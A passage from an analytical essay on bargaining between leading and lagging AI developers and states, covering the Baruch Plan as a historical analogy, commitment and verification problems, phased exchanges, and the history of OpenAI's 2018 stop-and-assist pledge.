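In the same volume, Fearon argues that falling behind in AI would be less dangerous for a nuclear power than many people suppose. He thinks even a much more advanced AI could not reliably find and destroy a well-hidden nuclear force or stop every way of delivering a bomb, so a state with such a force could resist coercion on anything it considered vital. If he is right, the leader's growing advantage would be worth less than its odds of winning imply, and the laggard would have less reason to panic. Brundage, another contributor, is more concerned that a state might strike first if it believed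 a rival was close to neutralizing its deterrent. The two views are compatible, because a government could hold that belief even if it were false.

A leader that is pulling away can lower the danger of preventive war by giving up some of its new strength. Fearon points out that European powers that gained territory sometimes allowed their rivals compensating gains, which reduced the incentive to attack. The equivalent for an AI leader would be sharing power, which it would need to offer before the laggard decided that time was running out.

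### Terms now or a better-informed rival later

A leader that expects to lose ground has the strongest reason to make an early offer. In the worked example, if the leader waited until its chance of winning had fallen to 55%, the most it could get would drop from 81% to 65%. It would also have less to offer, because access to its models and chips is worth less to a rival that has nearly caught up. Waiting also uses up the leader's catch-up time.

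An early offer can also be more likely to succeed because nobody knows yet who will win. Suppose two evenly matched developers know that one of them will soon pull ahead and have a 90% chance of winning, but don't know which. Racing is worth 35 to each today, and an equal split of a deal is worth 45, so both would sign. Once they know who is ahead, the favourite can expect 63 from racing, so it will refuse an equal split.

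Signing early therefore works like insurance. The equal terms probably wouldn't last, since the favourite would later ask for at least 63 of the 90. But the two sides would be renegotiating a deal worth 90 instead of running a race worth 70, so both would still have been right to sign. The argument applies better to the top American companies than to the United States and China, because those two countries both have a fair idea of who is ahead.

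The main reason to wait is that a rival may not yet see the need for a deal. This was one objection to *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed an agreement between the United States and China. According to a critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), China is a rising and confident power that leads in batteries, industrial robots, electricity and much else. It may not believe that being about eight months behind in AI threatens its future, and so may not want an exceptionally invasive treaty. The AI Futures Project replied that this would weaken its argument for why China would want a deal, but that the United States would have more reason to want one if China did catch up. In general, the group wrote, the side that is falling behind has more reason to make a deal.

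The worked example suggests that a rival's disbelief in the danger of racing is a weaker reason to wait than it seems. If only the laggard sees no extra danger in racing, the leader can get between 58% and 75% today. If the leader waits a year, and in that time the laggard becomes fully convinced of the danger but the leader's chance of winning falls to 55%, the most the leader could get is 65%, down from 75%. Waiting makes more sense if neither side sees any extra danger. Waiting can also help if the lead is growing, provided that the laggard doesn't act first.

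A leader that waits might also learn more about the risks. Kreps argues that a faster and more transparent race could be safer because it would shorten the period of uncertainty about rivals. Brundage replies, in effect, that speed is the danger, because companies already cut corners on safety and security to keep up with one another. A leader that waits for clearer evidence has to keep racing in the meantime, and some of the clearest evidence could come from an accident.

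The best argument for waiting is that compliance may be hard to verify. Vaynman and Volpe, writing in the same volume, say that AI falls in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are so intertwined that inspectors would have to look into a state's economic and military secrets. They suggest agreeing on ways to make military AI systems distinguishable from civilian ones, such as watermarks or separate hardware. If inspectors can't yet detect cheating, an early deal would commit an honest leader to slowing down while its rival might secretly continue. The laggard would have the same worry about the leader, and with more reason if it had less time to recover from the other side's cheating.

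### The Baruch Plan

The United States faced this choice in 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. It made an early offer, though not as early as some had wanted. In 1944, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr had urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and begin talks before anyone had a working bomb. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) reports that Bohr thought he had made an impression on Roosevelt, but that the main effect was to make the president wonder whether Bohr was a security risk.

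American officials disagreed about how long their nuclear monopoly would last. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two senior science advisers, warned that other countries could catch up within four years. Many others expected to stay ahead for much longer. As late as 1948, General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, likened Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to a car. Officials who thought like Groves had no reason to hurry or to offer generous terms.

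The first detailed American plan came from a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal in March 1946, with the physicist Robert Oppenheimer as the leading technical adviser. It proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and every plant that could contribute to a bomb. The authority would spread its plants across several countries, so that no state would be left far ahead of the others if the arrangement collapsed. This addressed the commitment problem directly by reducing what a country would gain from breaking the agreement.

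In June, Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed as negotiator, presented a tougher version to the United Nations. He added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no country be able to veto it in the Security Council. He also wanted the process to begin with a survey of Soviet resources, with the United States giving up its bombs only at the end.

Zaidi and Dafoe call this order of steps a hidden American veto, because the United States would learn where the Soviet mines and laboratories were before giving up much itself, and could then abandon the process and keep its bombs. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, made the same objection at the time. He argued that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining assets, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium supplies, and that Baruch was asking it to give up both before the United States decided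 whether to continue. Inspections could also have revealed targets for American bombers.

Five days later, Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order. His plan would ban atomic weapons first and require their owners to destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, he wanted to consider how to check compliance only after the ban was in place. Each country would punish its own violators, and the Security Council veto would remain. The United States would have had to give up its only advantage while the Soviet Union remained free to build a bomb in secret.

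The two sides argued at length over the veto, which probably mattered much less than the order of steps. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann all pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the only serious response would be the threat of war, and no country needed the Security Council's permission for that. But Baruch had told the American public that the veto issue was essential, which left him little room to compromise.

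The Soviet position did move slightly, but not enough to produce an agreement. Cables described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that in November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal by Molotov, his foreign minister, for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system. On 30 December, the UN's atomic energy commission approved its report containing Baruch's plan, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). The Soviet veto in the Security Council then prevented the plan's adoption.

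Both countries continued their weapons programmes throughout the talks. In August 1949, the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, which surprised most American intelligence officials and ended the US monopoly after about four years. The United States responded by developing the far more powerful hydrogen bomb, and the world's stock of nuclear weapons grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

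### Could the offer have succeeded?

Historians disagree about whether the United States meant its offer seriously. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan* (1972) calls it "an early, serious attempt" at international control. According to *Truman Foreign Policy*, which takes a traditionalist view, revisionist historians have doubted the plan's sincerity, and Zaidi and Dafoe cite one historian who considers it obvious propaganda. In their own view, the scientists behind the Acheson–Lilienthal plan seem to have believed in it, but by mid-1946 the administration had lost hope, and both it and the Soviet Union were negotiating mainly for show.

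Summerscales (2026) writes in *The Race to Nonproliferation* that the Soviets were cautiously interested in the Acheson–Lilienthal version of the American offer but immediately rejected Baruch's. Oppenheimer later called Baruch's plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement." On this view, the United States might have done better by asking for less.

The evidence about Stalin supports the opposite conclusion. He launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe think that several causes would each have been enough to prevent agreement, including mistrust, conflicts over Europe and Stalin's refusal to let foreign inspectors in. They believe success would have required a very different situation, such as new Soviet leaders,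 or equal military power that made a symmetrical bargain easier to find.

They seem to be right that changing the veto or the order of steps would not have been enough. But American officials never considered concessions on the overall plan, so this is a judgement about an offer that nobody made. The case is even weaker evidence about Bohr's proposal. An approach in 1944 would have reached Stalin before he committed himself fully to the bomb, which he did only after Hiroshima. However, he already had spies inside the American project and may have seen little need to make concessions in return for information.

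When the United States proposed the Baruch Plan in 1946, its nuclear lead was shrinking, and the two sides disagreed about how quickly. Many American officials expected to stay ahead for many years and wanted terms that reflected this. Stalin expected to catch up, so he would not accept terms based on Soviet weakness at the time. An early offer gets the leader better terms only if the laggard also thinks the lead will matter.

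### How far the case applies to AI

An AI leader today is in a much weaker position than the United States was in 1946. The Soviet Union had no bomb then, while China has its own advanced models and trails by months. China would have to concede less in one respect, because a deal would not require it to accept a complete foreign monopoly. But there is much less time to negotiate. The 1946 talks lasted six months, about as long as some estimates of the entire American lead. Limits would also cost much more than limits on atomic energy did then, because private companies do most of the work on AI and the technology already has enormous commercial value.

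Being behind in AI may also keep mattering, however capable a rival's own systems become. By contrast, once a country can retaliate after a nuclear attack, more bombs add little to its security. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious plateau like this for AI. Without one, shifts in power could be larger and harder to bargain over than during the Cold War. Fearon's argument about nuclear deterrence suggests there would still be limits on what a leader could do with its advantage, at least against a nuclear power.

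Waiting for a rival to recognise the danger might work better with AI than it did with nuclear weapons. Everyone had seen what happened to Hiroshima and there was still no deal, but Stalin saw a weapon that somebody else had, which made him want one too. An AI system that escaped its developers' control could harm the country that built it as well as everyone else. Clear evidence of that danger might make a laggard more cautious instead of more eager, though it is difficult to provide before an accident.

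The Acheson–Lilienthal committee relied partly on "denaturing" nuclear fuel, mixing in another isotope to make the fuel difficult to use in bombs. Other scientists criticized the idea soon after the plan became public, and it never worked as the committee had hoped. An AI treaty that depended on untested monitoring chips for verification would take a similar risk.

Summerscales describes how satellites, seismic sensors and air sampling eventually allowed countries to monitor one another from a distance, which helped break the deadlock over inspectors. By then, the arms race had produced tens of thousands of weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, received much weaker powers than the authority Acheson and Lilienthal had wanted, but it still inspects nuclear sites today. From this history, Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) concludes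 that partial, targeted measures may be far more feasible than giving one body a monopoly on a dangerous technology. An AI leader could likewise make an early offer of limits that both sides can already check, and leave more demanding ones until inspectors can verify them. But by then it may have lost its lead, and much of its leverage with it.

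## Why would a rival believe the leader's promises?

*Sharing the AI Windfall* warns that a leader could become powerful enough to break nearly any promise with little consequence, because very advanced AI could give it new weapons, enormous wealth or even protection from nuclear attack. This worry applies to almost any deal the leader might propose. A rival that expects the leader to break its promises may turn down a deal it would otherwise want, even if that expectation is wrong.

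The argument rests on four premises, and each remedy attacks at least one of them.

| Premise | Remedies that attack it |
|---|---|
| The leader will get so far ahead that nobody can punish it | Limits on the leader as well as the laggard; outside inspectors who would notice its lead growing |
| Breaking its promise will then gain it more than it loses | Assets in escrow; ownership stakes; domestic law and treaty |
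| Whoever is in charge at that point may want to break it | A record of kept promises; domestic law |
| The laggard will already have given up something it can't get back | Small reversible steps; benefits delivered before restraint is due |

If all four are true, the laggard should refuse. But a remedy only has to make one of them doubtful enough for the laggard to risk agreeing.

### How overwhelming would the advantage be?

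Nobody knows whether AI could give one country an advantage that no other country could resist. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a very advanced system might be decisive against rivals with today's AI but not against rivals only slightly behind. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, also stresses the size of the gap, arguing that the United States would not become supreme just by reaching superintelligence a week before China.

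The objection is therefore strongest against a deal in which the rival stops and the leader continues. If both stop while they are only months apart, the leader may never gain enough of an advantage to break its promises safely.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, study the closely related problem of how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, so that they don't attack first. They note that a rival might doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get one, or that it would use one for conquest. If a rival gave each of these a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, it would see a one in eight chance of all three. A modest reassurance might then be enough, and might only need to last until the rival caught up. But if the rival is confident of all three, Patell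 and Guest think the available measures would probably not reassure it completely.

### Benefits delivered in advance

Patell and Guest use a simple model to explain why a generous payment, made before the rival has to do anything, would do very little to prove a leader's good faith. In the model, the leader is either restrained or aggressive, and the rival has to decide whether to attack without knowing which. A payment would reveal the leader's intentions only if an aggressive leader were less willing to make it than a restrained one.

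An aggressive leader would give up more to avoid a conflict than a restrained one would. Suppose a conflict would leave either leader 20 units worse off, and an aggressive leader could later gain 100 by exploiting its advantage. A restrained leader would give up as much as 20 to avoid the conflict, but an aggressive one would give up as much as 120, because peace now also gives it the chance to gain the 100 later.

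Delivering benefits in advance can still help, because the laggard keeps them whatever the leader's intentions are. This works best with things that stay useful without the leader's cooperation, such as cash or a power station. The laggard can also see that it has received them, which it can't do with a promise of military protection. But the leader then bears the risk that the laggard will take the benefits and carry on developing AI.

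### Escrow and ownership stakes

In an escrow arrangement, a third party holds some of the leader's assets, and the leader forfeits them if it breaks the agreement. Unlike a gift, the deposit makes breaking the agreement more expensive. In the example above, it would have to be worth at least 100 to deter an aggressive leader. A sum that seems enormous today might also be trivial to a country whose economy AI had transformed. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or using things that AI can't make more plentiful, such as historical artefacts.

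Patell and Guest also point out that if the custodian returns the deposit on a fixed date, the leader can wait until then and break its promise. Their most practical solution is to keep a large number of American AI chips in a country over which the United States has little control. Americans would use the chips remotely, so the chips could stay there indefinitely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke the agreement. A very powerful leader might try to take the chips back by force, but it would have to do so at the same moment it attacked its rival. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept anything like this today.

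Ownership stakes avoid one of these problems. If the laggard owned shares in the leader's AI companies, those shares would gain value as the leader succeeded. The laggard would also lose money if it sabotaged or overtook those companies, which gives it a reason to keep its side of the agreement.

Equity stakes are hard to make irrevocable. Shares exist under the leader's own laws, and a government that could ignore a treaty could also cancel foreign shareholdings. Stakes are more credible between two companies in the same country, as long as the courts remain powerful enough to enforce them against both.

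### Law, treaty and reputation

A leader could write its promise into domestic law or a treaty. Patell and Guest suggest, for example, that Congress could require the president to consult it before using force against another state. A president who broke the promise would then be defying Congress as well as a foreign rival. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country gained from it.

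A law can also fail to cover new technology. A 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or was expected to last, more than a week. An attack with autonomous weapons might involve no members of the armed forces and be over within a week.

A treaty can make penalties automatic. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, any participant could report a serious breach to the UN Security Council, and sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. An AI agreement could use the same mechanism, but the countries threatening Iran with sanctions were much stronger than Iran, while an AI leader with an overwhelming advantage would be stronger than the countries trying to punish it.

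A record of kept promises gives rivals a reason to doubt that the leader will want to cheat. *Sharing the AI Windfall* recommends that the United States start making smaller commitments about AI benefits now and keep them, so that rivals have some evidence to judge it by later. But governments change, and the same officials may want different things once they have more power. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. It is a serious weakness in relying on a track record, because promises that a country kept while others could retaliate are poor evidence of what it will do when they can't.

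### Access that the leader can switch off

Model access that the leader can revoke protects the leader if the laggard cheats. But the leader could also cut the laggard off even if it hadn't cheated, or threaten to do so to get better terms. *Sharing the AI Windfall* notes that revocable benefits therefore require more credibility from the leader than irrevocable ones.

Aarne and Petrie describe a possible compromise based on their proposed chips. The leader would place a model on the laggard's own hardware. The laggard could run it privately but not copy or modify it, and the leader could not take it back. This would remove much of the laggard's worry, but the technology is not ready, and the laggard would be left with an ageing model if the leader stopped sending new ones.

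### How would the leader know that the laggard had stopped?

The leader also has reason to doubt its rivals, since a laggard could accept the benefits of an agreement and keep developing in secret. Inspectors could check for this, but states often refuse inspections, and Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain why in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. Inspectors have to see enough to catch cheating, but what they see may also help the other side in a war or an arms race. They call this the transparency–security trade-off. If no level of inspection is both revealing enough for one side and safe enough for the other, there will be no agreement.

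Their clearest example is Iraq, which had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office responsible for hiding those programmes also ran Saddam Hussein's personal security. Inspectors needed access to that office and to his palaces to be sure the programmes had ended, but the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had already infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his resistance as a sign that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

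States have reached agreements when they could check compliance without inspectors. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count. They failed to limit air forces, because civilian factories could quickly switch to making military aircraft. Inspectors could have helped, but Britain feared they would discover how depleted its military stocks were.

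A better inspection method can also make agreement possible. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections of Soviet missile sites at any time and in any place, then realized that it couldn't accept such inspections itself. Later in the decade, the two countries agreed to more limited inspections as part of the 1987 treaty that eliminated their land-based intermediate-range missiles. At one missile factory, a sensor would detect whether a missile leaving the site was a banned type without revealing details of other missiles. This is good evidence for Coe and Vaynman's theory because the rivals and the weapons were the same in both rounds of talks, but it isn't conclusive because the Soviet leadership had changed in between.

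Large data centres, like battleships, are hard to hide, but their chips, like aircraft, can change uses quickly, serving customers one day and training a dangerous model the next. An inspector who read the code to find out what the chips were doing might learn the developer's most valuable methods. Inspections could therefore reduce the leader's lead, and they might reveal how far behind the laggard was and which of its buildings to attack.

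Aarne and Petrie's chips are meant to work like the missile sensor, by proving that a computation followed the rules without revealing anything else about it. But a government could claim to have lost some of its chips and use them in secret. Aarne and Petrie suggest chips that need a regularly renewed licence to run, so missing ones would stop working.

Neutral inspectors could also help if they reported only whether a country was complying. Both sides would have to trust them to report violations and keep everything else secret, and the infiltration of the inspection teams in Iraq is a reason for doubt. The laggard would also need inspectors in the leader's data centres. According to Patell and Guest, those inspectors would have to establish both that the leader's known systems were safe for other countries and that it had no unknown ones, which is much harder.

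### Why detection is not enough

Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection deters a violator only if it fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains. According to Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*, Iklé distinguished between a military response that only restores the situation that would have existed without the agreement and one that also punishes the violator. If the injured country only restores the situation, the violator can think, in Iklé's words, "heads you lose, tails we're even," because getting caught leaves it no worse off than if there had been no agreement.

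An AI leader that responds to cheating by going back to racing is only restoring the situation, and the laggard keeps whatever it learned in secret. To deter cheating, the laggard has to lose something it values. Coe and Vaynman's model can be used to work out how much. If future gains count as much as present ones, a party will comply when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × R ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that secret work succeeds before the next inspection, and τ is the chance that the inspection exposes work that hasn't yet succeeded. R is what the party gains from the deal and would lose if exposed. G is how much better off the party would be if the secret work succeeded than if there were no deal, and k is the cost of the work. The left side is the expected loss from cheating, and the right side is the expected gain.

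In the worked example from earlier sections, racing was worth 17.5 to the laggard, and a deal created an extra 20. Suppose that succeeding in secret would guarantee that the laggard wins a race with a 30% risk of catastrophe. That would be worth 70, so G is 70 − 17.5 = 52.5. Let k be 1 and λ be 10%. If the laggard receives the whole 20, inspectors need only a 12.5% chance of catching it each time, compared with 36% if it receives 10. A more generous deal can therefore work with less intrusive inspections.

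But if secret work has a 30% chance of succeeding between inspections, a reward of 20 requires a 62.5% chance of detection, and a reward of 10 isn't enough even if inspectors catch everything. Inspections therefore have to be frequent. They can also make cheating less rewarding, an effect that *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections* (1989) includes in its framework. A laggard hiding its work would probably have to use fewer chips and progress more slowly.

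The injured party must also be willing to respond. Iklé expected countries to hesitate if punishing a violation would endanger other policies they cared about more. Roberts adds that they may not be able to convince their allies that a violation occurred. When the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its proxies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, many friendly governments weren't persuaded. A secret training run could be just as hard to prove in public, especially if the evidence came from spies.

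Aarne and Petrie think that an agreement based on checking compliance would probably be more stable than one in which chips enforce the rules automatically. If one side is caught cheating when compliance is checked, the other can stop complying at once. With automatic enforcement, a state that had secretly found a way around the restrictions could race ahead while others were still trying to unlock their own chips. But a quick response helps only if it still matters to the cheat, and a leader with an overwhelming advantage might ignore it.

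### A phased exchange

Carrying out a deal in small steps reduces how much either side risks at once. Suppose a leader will pay a laggard 20 to shut down its advanced AI programme. Shutting down costs the laggard 12 and is worth 28 to the leader, so both gain 8. If the leader pays everything first, the laggard can keep the 20 and continue its programme. If the laggard shuts down first, the leader can refuse to pay.

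The leader and the laggard could instead divide the exchange into four steps. In each step, the leader pays 5 and the laggard then shuts down a quarter of its programme, which costs the laggard 3 and is worth 7 to the leader. Inspectors report before the next payment. The table shows what the laggard would save by taking a payment without shutting anything down, and what it would lose when the inspectors exposed it.

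| Step | Saved by cheating | Future gains lost | Total lost if it also forfeits a deposit of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 4 |

The laggard is most tempted to cheat after the last payment, when it has no future gains to lose. This can ruin the whole exchange, because a leader that expects cheating at step 4 won't make the fourth payment. Step 3 then becomes the last step and has the same problem, and so on back to the first. A deposit of 4, which a neutral custodian returns after the final inspection, would solve this. If inspectors had only a 60% chance of detecting cheating, the deposit would have to be at least 5.

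The leader has little reason to stop paying partway through, because each payment of 5 gets it something worth 7. It is most tempted after the fourth shutdown, when it could cut off any model access or cancel any shares included in the payments. If the laggard has dismantled its programme, it can do little in response. *Sharing the AI Windfall* therefore suggests that China might at first halt its programme without dismantling it, so that it could restart if the United States broke the agreement. In the example, the leader could lose up to 28 if the laggard restarted.

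A programme that can restart quickly is also easier to restart in secret, so the leader would want more inspections in return. If the leader kept developing AI throughout the four steps, it might be so far ahead by the end that the rival's threat to restart no longer worried it. Limits on the leader would therefore have to begin at the first step, along with limits on the rival.

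## What did OpenAI's promise to stop and assist a rival offer, and what became of it?

Unlike the laggards in earlier examples, OpenAI promised to hold back without asking for anything in return. In its 2018 Charter, a short statement of principles, it committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did. The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." OpenAI left the details to "case-by-case agreements," but said a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

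OpenAI promised to help a rival if the rival got ahead. The promise required nothing of OpenAI while OpenAI was ahead, and it did not commit any rival to helping OpenAI. OpenAI didn't specify whether it would provide staff, chips or money, what it would get in return, or what it would do if the other project turned down its help.

### Why a company might keep such a promise

OpenAI said it worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race that left too little time for safety. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* lists the clause among the arrangements meant to give the company good incentives. A leader that believed the promise wouldn't have to fear being overtaken by OpenAI, so it could use more of its lead for safety work. Other developers would also have a reason to be careful, because OpenAI would help only a safety-conscious project.

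OpenAI's own reason to stop was that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped someone else build safe AGI. The worked example from earlier sections gives an idea of how sincerely it would have to believe this. The laggard has a 25% chance of winning a race that carries a 30% risk of catastrophe, and stopping would cut the risk to 10%. Suppose the laggard values its own safe victory at 100 and the leader's at 100v. Racing is then worth 17.5 + 52.5v to the laggard, and stopping is worth 90v. It would stop without payment if v were above about 0.47. If v were 0.3, it would need a payment of about 6.

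The promise is easier to keep when the rival is far ahead. If the rival had a 90% chance of winning, v would only need to be above 0.26, but at even odds it would need to be above 0.64. But OpenAI's example trigger depends on how close the rival is to AGI, not on how far it is ahead of OpenAI. If the two companies were a month apart, both could have a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years, and the promise would then apply when OpenAI had the least reason to keep it.

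The promise also works badly if several companies are close. Suppose three developers have a 60%, 25% and 15% chance of winning, and the smallest stops to help the leader. If the other two race as hard as before, the risk stays at 30%, and the smallest has only given its chance of winning to someone else. It would do this only if it valued a rival's victory as highly as its own. If both trailing developers stopped and the risk fell to 10%, the smallest would need to value a rival's victory only about 0.34 times as highly as its own (v ≈ 0.34). One company's promise is therefore worth much less than the same promise from every company that might fall behind. The Charter also gives no rule for choosing between two rivals that both qualify.

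### Who decides whether a rival qualifies?

The Charter names no one to judge whether a rival qualifies for OpenAI's help, so OpenAI must assess its own competitors. In 2026 the obvious candidate was Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) describes a bitter battle between the two companies. A company that would lose a great deal by stopping can usually find something to criticise in a rival's safety practices, so OpenAI could easily conclude that no rival qualifies.

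In March 2026, some critics argued that the trigger had been met and that OpenAI should stop competing. The reply was that the clause set no binding test, which is correct on the wording, since OpenAI wrote only that a typical condition "might be" a better-than-even chance. Evidence that AGI is near would also not be enough by itself, because the project close to building it must share OpenAI's values, take safety seriously and be on course to get there first. But a promise this loose could hardly have reassured a rival deciding whether it was safe to slow down.

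OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft shows that a company can write a more definite test than the Charter's when money depends on it. Microsoft was to lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, cites reporting that the two companies at one point defined AGI as the ability to generate about $100 billion in profits. In October 2025 they agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI. The clause seems to have ended in April 2026. The Charter has never had a comparable definition or panel for its promise to rivals.

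OpenAI made the trigger even harder to apply in September 2026, when it released GPT-6 Astra and said the model likely marked the onset of AGI (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). If OpenAI has already built AGI, no rival can come close to building it first, so the promise no longer has any effect. But when a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). That makes it hard to hold the company to a promise that depends on the term.

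### Could anyone enforce it?

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in October 2025 it reorganized its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could have objected, first obtained 20 concessions, including that the new company adopt the Charter as the principles for carrying out its mission. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), from a campaign that had opposed the original plan, welcomes this as a renewed commitment to stop and assist. It adds that the promise isn't legally binding because it isn't in the company's certificate of incorporation.

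The attorneys general could presumably act if OpenAI abandoned the Charter, but they would find it much harder to act if OpenAI kept the Charter and decided that no rival qualified.

Investors are more likely to resist the promise than to enforce it. In decisions about safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not profits, but it's unclear whether a decision to stop competing would count as a safety or security decision. Shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, although those other than the nonprofit can't remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months.

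The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, could press the company to keep the promise, since it appoints the company's directors and can halt a model's release on safety grounds. But it also owns about a quarter of the company and will receive more shares if their value rises at least tenfold within 15 years, so helping a competitor win would probably cost it a lot of money. And according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review written a year after the restructuring, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to disclose any plans for putting the promise into practice, which would at least let outsiders see who would decide whether to stop and assist a rival.

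### The new principles of 2026

On 26 April 2026, OpenAI published five new principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expects "periods" in which OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. In *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, Desmarais (2026) compared the new text with the Charter and found that the new text doesn't mention stepping aside for another project. Collaborating for a period is a much weaker commitment than stepping aside, since OpenAI could resume competing afterwards.

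OpenAI hasn't clearly repealed the old promise. The Charter was still on its website in late June, and Altman's principles don't mention it. Altman promised to be open about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change, but didn't explain why he left this one out. In a policy agenda dated 3 June, OpenAI (2026) described its work as guided by the five new principles. The Charter remains a public commitment, and the attorneys general required the company to adopt it, but a rival would be unwise to rely on the promise.

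By November 2026, OpenAI was advocating limits that would apply to several companies at once. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Altman and Brockman want AI companies to agree on how far superintelligence may surpass people, with safeguards in place before each increase. This approach suits a close race better than one company's promise to withdraw, but it restrains nobody until the others agree, whereas OpenAI could have kept its old promise without their agreement. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also argues that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. That is a serious objection to stop-and-assist, which would put more talent and computing power behind the developer already in the lead.

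### What if the leader made the offer?

A leader could reverse the clause by inviting a laggard to stop its frontier work and join the leader's project. Unlike OpenAI, the leader would need to say in advance what the laggard had to stop, who would judge compliance and what the laggard would receive. It could offer shares, jobs for the laggard's researchers and a say in when to train or release new models. It would also have to accept limits on its own pace, because otherwise the laggard would be helping it race.

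A full merger would solve the problem that two rivals can't both be first, because the owners of both would share the victory. In the two-party example, a merger would benefit both sides if the laggard's owners received between about 19% and 42% of the combined company. This assumes that the merged company, no longer having to compete, lowers the risk to 10%. If it kept going at full speed and the risk stayed at 30%, it would be worth 70, the same as the two companies' combined value in the race, so there would be no gain to share.

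After a merger, researchers who disliked the new arrangement could still leave and start another company, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI. Competition law might also prevent the merger. Even joint safety work by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google has raised antitrust concerns, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026).

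### Deals through a matchmaker

Developers could instead help one another while staying independent. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes a neutral body that would arrange for pairs of developers to share chips, data and some discoveries. Sharing would speed up both developers, so the body would charge a fee equal to the expected harm from the speed-up and spend it on alignment research. Economists call such a fee a Pigouvian tax.

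The proposal builds on a 2025 model by Tan, in which each developer's project changes in value over time and the developer chooses when to deploy it. Above the preemption threshold, V_P, a developer would rather deploy first than let its rival do so. Above the survival threshold, V_S, deploying first is worth more than it costs, including the expected damage from a misaligned system. The thresholds are

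V_P = I / [(1 − 2S)π]

V_S = [I + (1 − π)D] / [(1 − S)π]

Here I is the cost of deployment, S is the follower's share of the prize, π is the chance that the system is safe and D is the damage if it isn't. The first formula omits D because both developers suffer the damage whichever one deploys. If V_P is lower than V_S, a developer whose project is worth an amount between the two will deploy even though it expects to lose by doing so. Tan calls this range the Suicide Region.

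For example, if I = 10, S = 0.2, D = 100 and π = 0.7, the region runs from about 24 to 71. Safety research narrows it by raising π, and it disappears when π reaches about 0.97.

Developers will use the matchmaker only if its fee is lower than both their gain from sharing and the cost of arranging a deal themselves. Kapelko assumes that direct deals are expensive because developers must find complementary resources, divide the intellectual property, write contracts and check compliance. One failed deal fits this assumption. Ehsan (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the two companies planned to test each other's models but dropped the plan after reaching the contract stage. Two developers could also meet through the matchmaker and then avoid its fees, but Kapelko expects the threat of exclusion from future deals to deter this when there are only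 a few developers.

The size of the fee is a bigger problem. Kapelko's formula is

r = λe^(−λτ) × D × 2(k − 1)/μ

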